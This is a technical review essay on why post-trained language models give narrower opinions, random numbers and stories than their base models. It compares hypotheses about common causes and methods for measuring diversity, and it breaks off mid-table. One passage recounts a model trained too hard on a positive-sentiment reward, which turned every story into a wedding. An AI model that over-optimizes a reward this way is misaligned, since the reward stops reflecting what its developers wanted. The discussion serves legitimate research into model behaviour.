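# Do narrowed opinions in language models share a cause with their narrowed stories, random numbers and ideas?

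## What narrows after post-training, and the question of a common cause

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Post-training is all the further training that developers use to turn it into an assistant. A side effect of post-training is output homogenization, in which the model gives fewer distinct answers than the base model did to requests that have many acceptable answers. When the question is contested and the answers concentrate on one option or stance, the effect is called opinion collapse. Researchers disagree about whether opinion collapse is output homogenization appearing in survey questions or a separate effect with its own cause.

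The contrast is clearest with random numbers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly. Four post-trained versions all leaned towards 7, and Meta's own version gave 7 most of the time.

Survey answers from the same family narrow too. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave the models short descriptions of respondents to the World Values Survey, a multi-country poll, and asked how each person would answer. The base model's answers had 1.22 times the standard deviation of the real ones. After the first stage of post-training, the ratio was 0.59. For stories, the nearest figures come from another open family, Olmo 3. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output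 diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 stories for each prompt and estimated how many distinct stories each set contained, from 1 (all alike) to 16 (nothing in common). The base model scored 6.9 and the finished assistants scored about 2.6.

These are three different measurements. Ziaei took the single most probable answer for each described person, so the ratio reflects differences between imagined respondents, not repetition across samples. Some of the lost spread was probably noise. The base model's answers varied more than real people's do and matched their actual answers 50.3 percent of the time, while always picking each question's most common answer would have matched 52.6 percent of the time. The language model that Karouzos and colleagues used as a judge rated the narrower stories better than the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons.

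### Where the variety sits

A language model processes and produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it allows the same prompt to produce different answers. The software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

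Repetitive answers could therefore come from the model's distribution or from the way the software samples from it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, separated the two by calculating the distribution directly. For each whole number in a range, Ansari multiplied together the probabilities of the tokens that spell it and the probability that the model stops there. This gives the answer distribution for those spellings without sampling error. For numbers from 1 to 30, a common sampling rule that discards the least likely tokens added a median of 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to about 0.97. Post-training added between 0.115 and 0.831, depending on the model. Most of the narrowing in random numbers is therefore in the model's distribution.

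### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to make them more probable. The effect on variety depends heavily on the examples. If a prompt has only one example response, a model that fit the examples perfectly would give that response every time, but if ten examples answered the prompt with ten different numbers, it would give each number equally often.

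Preference optimization comes next and uses judgements of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict the judgements of human raters, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Both usually include a KL penalty, which punishes departure from the starting model. With $r$ for the reward, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

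$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)),$$

and the exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two survey answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.1, that answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β at 0.02, about 148 times as likely. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model this way. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.) But two answers with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model.

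Many developers add a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check rather than a rater. The check might be whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. The developers of Olmo 3, and of the Tulu 3 models built on Llama 3.1, have released a copy of the model after each stage, so outsiders can see which stages reduce variety.

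### A first diagnosis and its correction

Nobody outside OpenAI had such copies of its models in November 2022, when the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a researcher who writes as janus. The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which follows instructions, with the older base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied that there was no one answer, in nearly the same wording across samples.

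Janus first suspected that the model had learned a stock, inclusive reply to controversial questions so as to alienate nobody. That explains little besides opinions, and janus gave it up after looking at other kinds of output. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured one number, usually 97, 33 or 42. A comic story about a lawyer hired by an AI system kept reaching the same early ending, in which the narrator leaves. It is hard to see why anyone would have rewarded either habit. Raising the temperature did not help much. The answers about bugs barely changed at 1.4 and soon broke down into nonsense at 1.9.

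*Mysteries of mode collapse* also reported an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. A team there had accidentally trained a model too hard to maximize a reward for positive sentiment, and its continuation of every story opening ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case, the model broke off the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The post attributed all of this to RLHF, including in its original title.

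Less than two weeks later, janus corrected the diagnosis in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reporting that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI later described its method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given 7 out of 7. The observations still held, and optimization against a reward could still explain the wedding parties, which came from a different model trained that way. But the random numbers and repeated endings from text-davinci-002 needed another explanation.

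In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested the next model in the series, text-davinci-003. OpenAI did train this model with RLHF, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains. The preference for 97 was gone. The post tentatively concluded that there was no strong reason to expect more narrowing from RLHF than from supervised fine-tuning.

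One reader objected that the post measured uncertainty about the next token, which can stay high even when every story ends with the same wedding, reached in different ways. The same reader found text-davinci-003's poems far more uniform than its predecessor's. The discussion of the earlier correction also raised the possibility that supervised fine-tuning had only copied a narrowing produced by RLHF. According to OpenAI's Jan Leike, the highly rated outputs used to train text-davinci-002 came from "a mix of previously trained models", and some of those may have been through RLHF. According to the follow-up post's reply, text-davinci-003 did not show the narrowing in question. This is some evidence against the possibility, but it is not decisive, because OpenAI had published neither the data nor the intermediate models.

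Later work directly measured how each training stage affects diversity, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* was an early attempt. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the narrowing, despite the better data. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares one-word answers from 105 models, cites earlier studies that variously attribute the narrowing to preference optimization, supervised fine-tuning or the mathematical form of the training objective.

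### Three hypotheses

Hypothesis (a) is that one cause narrows every kind of output. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short online overview, takes roughly this view. It lists dull prose, compulsive rhyming, poor random numbers and uniform simulated populations together as side effects of preference learning and similar tuning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more technical version, tracing the loss of variety to maximizing expected reward over finished outputs.

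Hypothesis (b) is that there are several causes, each of which narrows more than one kind of output. For instance, uniform example responses might narrow stories and numbers, while raters' tastes might narrow stories and opinions.

Hypothesis (c) is that opinions narrow for separate reasons, such as a lopsided pool of raters or deliberate training in how to handle politics. Janus's first guess about the bugs is an example of this hypothesis. Dierking and colleagues showed that this sort of cause would be sufficient. They trained models on one side of everyday cultural-value dilemmas, and the models came to favour that side by default, even on topics absent from the training and in free-form answers. Their set-up is not meant to describe deployed models, so it leaves open whether ordinary opinion collapse arises this way.

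The hypotheses predict different things.

| Hypothesis | Timing in training | Variation across models | Transfer of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One cause | Within one model's training, every kind of output narrows at the same stage | Models that narrow most on surveys also narrow most on numbers and stories | Removing the cause widens every kind |
| (b) Several shared causes | Losses come at several stages, in proportions that differ by kind | Kinds that share a cause vary together, others less so | Removing one cause widens several kinds, each only in part |
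| (c) Separate cause for opinions | Opinions narrow at a stage, or with data, that leaves the other kinds alone | Narrowing of opinions is unrelated to narrowing elsewhere | Removing the cause widens opinions and nothing else |

None of these tests is conclusive. Timing can mislead because an output with little variety left has little more to lose. In one Olmo 3 line, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 62 percent of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4 percent. In a second line, with different training data, the figures were 38 and 23 percent. So two kinds of output could appear to narrow at different stages only because one had already lost most of its variety. Narrowing at the same stage is also weak evidence of a common cause, since a single stage can contain several causes.

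Comparisons across models need to measure how much each model narrows, not which answer it settles on. In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models in Ansari's study, the post-trained model chose numbers less evenly, but the pairs converged on different numbers, and the base model's most common number did not predict the post-trained model's. The amount of training is also a confounder, because a developer who trains a model more heavily may narrow all of its outputs at once, even if the causes have nothing else in common.

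Transfer is probably the most informative of the three, provided that the remedy acts on a cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports fine-tuning four models on human responses to three large opinion surveys. This kind of training supplies the missing spread directly, so it could work perfectly without showing why the spread had gone. If the same models' stories did not improve, that would not count for much against hypothesis (a). Ziaei used a much more general remedy, mixing a post-trained model's answers with those of an unaligned one, which raised the ratio to human spread from 0.51 to 0.62. Mixing in a more varied source will add some variety to any kind of output, whatever caused the narrowing, so improvement across several kinds would be only weak evidence for (a).

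### What depends on the answer

Suppose a developer wants to restore a range of opinions. If hypothesis (a) is right, any remedy that removes the common cause will work, and the developer can track progress with a random-number test, which is easy to run and has an undisputed right answer. If hypothesis (c) is right, the same test would be misleading, because a model could produce perfectly evenly distributed numbers and inventive stories while still taking one side of every political question. The developer would have to change the raters or the training examples on contested subjects. Hypothesis (b) would require the most work, because each cause needs its own repair and fixing one would give only partial results.

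A general remedy also makes all the model's answers more varied, including on factual questions where users want one reliable answer, and it may undo some of the improvement that post-training made to stories. If narrowed opinions have a separate cause, a developer can avoid most of these drawbacks by treating that cause alone.

Ziaei's most accurate model, a Tulu 3 model with extra training on the World Values Survey, kept half of the spread in human opinion overall but only 11 percent of it for Nigeria. A researcher who used it to test a policy on simulated Nigerians would see near-agreement where real Nigerians differ.

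A model's range of opinions can also refer to either its default behaviour or its steerability. Default behaviour is what the model says when nobody has requested a viewpoint, which tests such as OpinionQA can measure by putting poll questions to it. Steerability is how well the model adopts a viewpoint when told to. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training damaged both. They then fine-tuned the narrowed models only on questions about which of two answers fits a described viewpoint. This restored much of the lost steerability, but the default answers stayed mostly on the side that the one-sided training had favoured.

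## Measuring narrowing so that different kinds of output can be compared

Studies of opinions, random numbers and stories report narrowing in different units, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether a model's opinions narrowed as much as its stories did. Comparing the two requires a common unit and a comparable starting point, and the answer can depend on which ones researchers choose.

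### Answers from a fixed list

A survey question, or a request for a number from 1 to 10, has a fixed list of $k$ permitted answers, so a model's behaviour comes down to $k$ probabilities. Entropy measures how even those probabilities are:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

The entropy $H$ of a distribution over $k$ possible answers is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and $\log_2 k$ bits when every answer is equally likely. The effective number of answers, $2^{H}$, converts entropy to a count, which is easier to read. A distribution with an effective number of 4 has the same entropy as four equally likely answers. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) traces the idea to ecology, where it gives an effective number of species. The effective number has the advantage that its ratios are meaningful. If ten equally likely answers shrink to five, the effective number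 halves.

Entropy ignores which answers are common. A model that gives the most popular answer 95 percent of the time has the same entropy as one that gives the least popular answer 95 percent of the time. Total variation distance registers the difference, because it compares the model's probabilities $p$ with a reference distribution $q$ answer by answer:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}|p_i-q_i| .$$

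Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. For the numbers from 1 to 30, the greatest possible distance from an even spread is 29/30, or about 0.97, which was the top of Ansari's scale. But the distance also grows when a model is too varied, or varied in the wrong places, so a large distance alone does not show narrowing.

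Standard deviation, which Ziaei used, instead measures how far answers spread along a scale. A model that split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have the largest possible standard deviation but only two effective answers.

### Free text

Stories and essays have no fixed list of answers to count, so the simplest measures look for repeated wording, such as the share of short word sequences in a set of responses that are unique. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, showed that this is not enough to detect variety in meaning. They asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to questions such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Some workers had to vary the meaning, and one set ran from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really." Others had to change the words but keep much the same meaning,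 and produced five ways of saying that little had happened. Human raters could separate the two kinds of set well, but the unique-sequence measure could not.

Post-training can make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied. In one of the Olmo 3 lines that Karouzos and colleagues tested, a score for varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If only wording were measured, the finished model would seem much more diverse.

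That second score was an embedding distance. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. The embedding distance is one minus this similarity, averaged over all pairs of responses.

The average distance can understate a loss of variety. Suppose a large set of stories falls into equally common groups, where stories in the same group are identical and stories in different groups have nothing in common. Two groups give an average distance of about 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875. A collapse from eight groups to four would therefore halve the variety but lower the score by only a seventh. Embeddings are also particularly weak at comparing opinions. An essay for the death penalty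 and an essay against it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their vectors may lie close together even though a study of opinion needs to detect the disagreement.

Contradiction scoring addresses this more directly, using a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, ran one on every pair of responses in both directions, scored each result 1 for a contradiction, −1 for an implication and 0 otherwise, and added up the scores. The total depends on the number of pairs, so only sets of the same size are comparable.

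They tested the score on the dialogue replies that Tevet and Berant had collected. Its rank correlation with whether the workers had varied the meaning was 0.59, rising to 0.62 when each judgement was weighted by the classifier's confidence. Human raters reached 0.63, one embedding measure 0.59 and the unique-sequence measure 0.34. On another collection of replies, written by a model at different temperatures, the unique-sequence measure did better than the basic contradiction score, with a correlation with temperature of 0.89 against 0.58. Tevet and Berant took results of this kind to mean that temperature mostly changes how a model says things rather than what it says.

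Contradiction scoring also has drawbacks. Two stories about different people in different places neither imply nor contradict each other, so they should add nothing to the score, however inventive they are. Contradictions also do not always reflect several viewpoints. On prompts about contested values, the embedding diversity of one Olmo 3 line fell by 78 percent, yet its answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several stances or was incoherent.

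The Vendi score brings free text closest to the unit used for fixed lists. A researcher takes $n$ responses, fills an $n\times n$ table $K$ with their pairwise similarities, and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$. These add up to 1, and each is the weight of one independent direction in which the responses vary. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

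The Vendi score is 1 when all responses are identical and $n$ when $n$ responses are wholly unrelated. If similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for any other, the score is the effective number of answers in the sample. The counts of distinct stories from Olmo 3 are Vendi scores.

The common unit does not make the numbers fully comparable, because the result depends on the similarity function. The score also cannot exceed the number of samples, so 16 stories can never count as more than 16 effective stories, however many different ones the model could write. Nor does the score measure quality, so 16 unrelated pieces of nonsense would score very well. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using it with a measure of quality.

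Language models can also judge variety. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), their ratings agreed with expert annotators' 80.6 percent of the time. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared judges, embeddings and word sequences across 60 experimental conditions. For novelty, the average scores from judges and embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.91, but agreement was weaker for individual outputs. So the choice of measure may matter little when a study averages over many prompts to rank methods of producing creative text. That is reassuring for stories, but it does not show whether the same measures would detect a loss of political viewpoints. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, also warn that using models to judge model outputs is circular, since models rate text more highly when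 it resembles their own. In their view, nobody has yet validated a measure on the kinds of prompt and at the scale used in current claims of homogenization.

### The reference distribution

Whether an effective number of 1.2 counts as narrowing depends on the reference distribution, the spread that the researcher takes as the standard. When a question has one right answer, an effective number this low is not a problem.

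For random numbers, the standard is an even spread over the range. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this standard in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, where they define diversity as the effective number of valid answers divided by the number of valid answers that exist. They assume that all valid answers are equally good, which suits dice and lotteries but not surveys. For surveys, the natural standard is the share of people who chose each option, and those shares are rarely equal.

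Human shares are hard to compare with a model's because they come from thousands of people answering once each, while the model's come from one system answering many times. One person asked the same question repeatedly would mostly give the same answer, and nobody would call that a collapse. Comparing a model with a population makes sense when the model stands in for many people, as in a simulated survey, or talks to so many people that its habits could influence public opinion. This does not mean that every assistant should answer at random in proportion to the polls.

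One-word choices, such as naming a tree, have no correct distribution, but psychologists have recorded which members of a category people tend to name, and *The One-Word Census* uses those records as a standard. Stories have no agreed standard. Human stories could provide one, but they are increasingly hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered a small set of crowdworkers' answers to three prompts, suspected that language models had written most of them, and did not use them as a baseline.

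An example shows how much a common unit can help with the comparison. Suppose people's answers to a survey question are split 30, 30, 20, 15 and 5 percent over its five options, while a model picks one of the two most popular options 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. Suppose also that the same model, asked for a number from 1 to 10, says 7 in 80 percent of draws and divides the rest evenly among the other nine numbers.

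| Measure | People | Model's survey answers | Share kept | Even spread of numbers | Model's numbers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that occur at all | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Entropy in bits | 2.13 | 0.29 | 13% | 3.32 | 1.36 | 41% |
| Effective number of answers | 4.4 | 1.2 | 28% | 10 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 1 divided by the largest share | 3.3 | 1.1 | 32% | 10 | 1.3 | 13% |

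The model's effective number is roughly a quarter of the reference's in both cases. The total variation distances are also close, at 0.65 for the survey and 0.70 for the random numbers. But this similarity depends on the measure, because the opinions look far more narrowed when judged by entropy, and the random numbers look more narrowed when judged by the share of the most common answer. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of effective numbers that give rare items more or less weight, and the top and bottom rows of the table correspond to the family's two extremes.

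Even if different kinds of output matched on every measure of narrowing, that would not prove they share a cause. Raters with the same political outlook could have made the survey answers lopsided, and example responses full of sevens could have done the same to the random numbers.

Unequal losses would not prove different causes, because the size of a loss also depends on the starting distribution. For example, suppose a single process squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. It would lower the effective number for the human survey shares from 4.4 to 3.7, but it would not change an even spread over ten numbers, because all ten are equally likely. Comparing the sizes of losses is therefore useful mainly across many models or training stages.

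### When a base model's survey answers look diverse

Comparing a post-trained model with its own base model requires no outside standard, and for stories it is often the only option. The comparison assumes that the base model's variety was worth having, which is doubtful for surveys.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. They recorded the probability of each answer letter and rescaled them to add up to 1. People's answers are almost evenly split on some questions, such as the respondent's sex, and nearly unanimous on others, such as whether the respondent gave birth in the past year. The base models' entropy hardly followed this pattern. It varied much more between models than between questions, and tended to be higher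 in larger models. Much of the difference came from a tendency, especially strong in small models, to pick whichever answer was labelled A.

To cancel out such habits, the researchers asked each question with the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged the results. After this correction, base models of all sizes spread their answers almost evenly across the options on every question.

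An even spread of this sort can arise with no variety at all. Imagine a model that always answers A. With "yes" listed first it answers yes every time, and with "no" listed first it answers no every time. The average is 50/50, the highest entropy possible for two options, although each version of the question had a completely predictable answer. If $p_o$ is the model's distribution under order $o$ and $\bar p$ is the average over $m$ orders, then

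$$H(\bar p)=\frac1m\sum_{o=1}^{m}H(p_o)+\frac1m\sum_{o=1}^{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The first term measures how much the answers vary when the options stay in a fixed order. The second measures how much the answers shift when the options are reordered, a shift that has nothing to do with opinion. A study that reports only the total mixes the two.

High entropy when the answer options stay in a fixed order is not enough either, because a model that ignored the question would also spread its answers evenly. Human disagreement has more structure. Someone who wants lower taxes still wants them when the options are reordered, and people disagree more on some questions than on others.

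After post-training, the models' entropy varied more from question to question but was still generally higher than that of the census answers. Most models came no closer to the census figures, although the largest seemed to. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. So some of the entropy that a model loses in post-training may be noise that disappears as the model begins to respond to the question. The noise in the answers of Ziaei's base model also suggests this.

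The newest models in the study were from the Llama 3 and GPT-4 generation, and the census questions concern facts about a person, not opinions. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on several large opinion surveys and found that models generally looked most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. Answers close to chance are enough to explain this similarity, which a study could easily misread as sympathy with those groups.

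A model that gives one answer 95 percent of the time under every ordering of the options has still narrowed, whatever its base model did. But the base model's entropy is a poor measure of how many opinions post-training removed. Random numbers do not have this problem, because the goal is an even spread and it does not matter whether noise produced it.

### Temperature and prompt format

Sampling settings can create or hide a difference. If a model splits 70/30 between two one-token answers at a temperature of 1, it splits about 80/20 at 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at 0.6 to keep the comparison fair, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The base model's lead in diversity would probably have been larger at 1.0.

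Raising the temperature of the post-trained model until its entropy matches the base model's does not solve the problem, because some of the extra entropy comes from broken text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that unusual but valid continuations sit among invalid ones far down a model's ranking of possible tokens, so a higher temperature makes both more likely. They therefore report validity, the total probability of acceptable responses, separately from diversity. With commercial models, researchers may not know the true temperature. *The One-Word Census* requests a temperature of 1.0 everywhere but notes that providers do not apply such requests uniformly. If the model is open, researchers can avoid the issue by calculating the probabilities directly, as Ansari did for numbers.

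Prompt format also matters because a base model continues a document while an assistant responds to a request, so the same prompt may not test both fairly. Differences in response length can distort a measure. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census*, an embedding measure rated the Chinese model ernie-4.5 as having the most unusual content, but this was because of its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, it gave rather conventional answers. But a length limit can change the answers. Models named oak as a tree about 95 percent of the time with or without the one-word limit, while the most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

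Surveys are also harder to measure because assistants often decline to take a side. Rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters discards everything else the model might have said, so a model that declined 90 percent of the time and split its other answers evenly would look perfectly balanced. Counting refusals as another answer would make the same model look collapsed. Either method can be reasonable, but a study has to use the same one before and after post-training.

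### Broken text and diversity among good outputs

Base models often produce text that doesn't do what the prompt asked, and most measures count this as variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* by using computer programs, which can be checked objectively. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and collected 32 programs for each from models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They counted a program as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input, and counted two valid programs as the same if all their outputs matched.

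The base version of Llama 3.1 looked the most diverse when measured by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran. When the researchers counted only variety among valid outputs, post-trained models scored higher than base models, and preference-optimized models scored higher than those with only supervised fine-tuning. They found the same ordering for stories when a language model judged both quality and similarity.

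Among valid programs alone, the preference-optimized models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones. They scored higher because so many more of their programs worked, so the result does not show that preference optimization leaves variety intact. Suppose one model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 32 valid programs with 12 different behaviours. The second gives its user more to choose from, but it has the narrower distribution over acceptable answers. The story score multiplies dissimilarity by quality, so there too a large enough gain in quality can outweigh a loss of variety.

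Total diversity matters to a user who wants many usable ideas. Finding the cause of narrowing requires measuring diversity among acceptable outputs, because a model can lose diversity either by making fewer errors or by producing fewer good alternatives. In Olmo 3, narrowing among correct outputs accounted for 38 percent of the lost diversity on one set of programming tasks and 83 percent on a test of following instructions. Survey answers don't need to be filtered for errors, since every option is acceptable. A comparison that leaves errors in will therefore tend to exaggerate the narrowing of stories and programs relative to that of opinions.

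### Similarity that comes from the prompt

Embedding measures can also make different ideas look alike. The widely cited Artificial Hivemind study, which reported that models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so almost any writer's answers would count as convergent by this test.

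They proposed a stricter standard, the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. They identified such pairs in the original study's responses in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model label each response's main idea. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. Without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell how much of it is specific to models.

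The same effect lowers Vendi scores. If 16 stories all had different ideas but every pair had a similarity of 0.7, their Vendi score would be only 3.9. Embedding models differ in how similar they rate stories with different ideas, so this figure does not apply to the Olmo 3 stories. But because of this effect, a score of 4 for stories may not represent the same amount of variety as a score of 4 for survey answers.

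Counts of ideas also depend on decisions about what to count. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but some responses offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, it was 1.9. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling images nearly tripled one embedding measure over a range of topics, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

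### Repetition within a model and agreement between models

Samples from one model can repeat each other (within-model homogeneity), and different models can give similar answers (between-model homogeneity). Pooling answers from several models mixes the two. Schaeffer and colleagues separate them with three quantities borrowed from ecology: the average variety within each model's responses (alpha), the differences between the models' average responses (beta) and the variety of the whole pool (gamma).

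Either kind of homogeneity can occur without the other. In *The One-Word Census*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while other models usually named cheddar. Its own answers did not vary, but they added variety to the pool. Conversely, if every model in a group produced perfectly even random numbers, each model's output would be varied but their distributions would be identical.

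The loss of variety between a base model and its post-trained version is a change within one model. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of this loss, since models could agree because they learned from much the same web text before post-training. The cheese example also shows why a survey of many models might find little agreement even if each model had narrowed to a single answer of its own.

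### A checklist for comparing kinds of output

- Give the effective number of answers as a share of a stated reference and, separately, as a share of the base model's figure. Add the share of the commonest answer.
- Ask survey questions with the options in several orders, and separate the variety within an order from the shifts between orders.
- Check that the base model's answers depend on the question before treating their entropy as diversity of opinion.
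- Match the number of samples and the temperature, and use prompts that each model can follow.
- In free text, set aside invalid responses first and then measure the variety of meaning among the rest. For contested questions, count stances.
- Decide in advance how to count refusals and responses that offer several answers.
- Measure repetition within each model before pooling models.
- Compare changes across many models or training stages, since a single pair of equal or unequal losses says little about cause.

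## Testing survey answers

Researchers usually test a model's opinions by showing it a multiple-choice question from an opinion poll and reading the probability of each answer letter. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, into a test of this kind called OpinionQA. It has 1,498 questions on subjects from abortion to automation, and the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

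The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and ends where the answer letter should come. Santurkar and colleagues took the probability of each letter as the next token, left out any option to refuse, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared these probabilities with the share of people who chose each option.

Most poll options have an order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all", and picking a neighbouring option is a smaller error than picking the opposite one. Total variation distance treats both errors alike. The Wasserstein distance, which OpinionQA uses, also counts how far along the scale the probability would have to move. Suppose a question has $N$ ordered options. If $F_m(j)$ is the model's total probability for the first $j$ options and $F_h(j)$ is the share of people who chose one of them, the similarity score for that question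 is

$$1-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}|F_m(j)-F_h(j)| .$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match, but a model can score nearly as high by ignoring the question and spreading its answers evenly. If people split 20, 30, 30 and 20 percent over four options, such a model scores 0.97, while a model that always picks the second option scores 0.70. Random answering may therefore explain why ada, one of the smallest models in the study, matched the opinions of US moderates better than the other eight did.

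### Concentration on one option

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 showed the clearest concentration in OpinionQA, typically giving a single option more than 99 percent of the probability. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99 percent. Refusals explain little of this concentration, because post-trained models rarely chose the refusal option in the multiple-choice format.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found similar cases with questions asked in many countries. Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey. They gave it to one post-trained model from the AI company Anthropic. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model put 1.35 percent of its probability on the economy. In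 the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy. If we treat the question as having only two answers, the model's effective number of answers is 1.07 and the Americans' is 1.97.

This example shows how strong the concentration can be, but Durmus and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and they had no base model for comparison. Santurkar and colleagues did test base models, and their results varied by developer. For US moderates, the similarity score was 0.792 for OpenAI's base model davinci and 0.705 for text-davinci-003. A model that the company AI21 Labs had tuned with human feedback scored 0.804, almost the same as the company's untuned model of similar size, at 0.810. (AI21 had published little about its training, so the untuned model may not have been a pure base model.)

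The OpenAI models also allow a rough comparison between opinions and random numbers. Although text-davinci-003 had lost text-davinci-002's preference for 97, it matched moderates' opinions less well (0.705 against 0.763). This fits hypothesis (a), a single common cause, rather badly. The evidence is weak, though, because a model can stop favouring one number without choosing all numbers equally often, and a worse match with the public doesn't necessarily mean that its answers are less varied.

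### Base and post-trained models compared

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, compared post-trained models with their base versions more systematically, using 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that both Americans and Japanese had answered. A base model may not reply with a letter, so they put three example questions with answers before each real one. They repeated this five times with randomly chosen example answers and averaged the probabilities.

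They also ran a control in which they randomly reassigned each model's probabilities to the options. This preserves the entropy but removes any information about which answers are popular. The table gives the average entropy and the average Jensen–Shannon distance from Americans' answers, which is 0 for identical distributions. Each cell shows the base model first and the post-trained model second.

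| Base model | Post-trained model | Entropy | Distance from Americans | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
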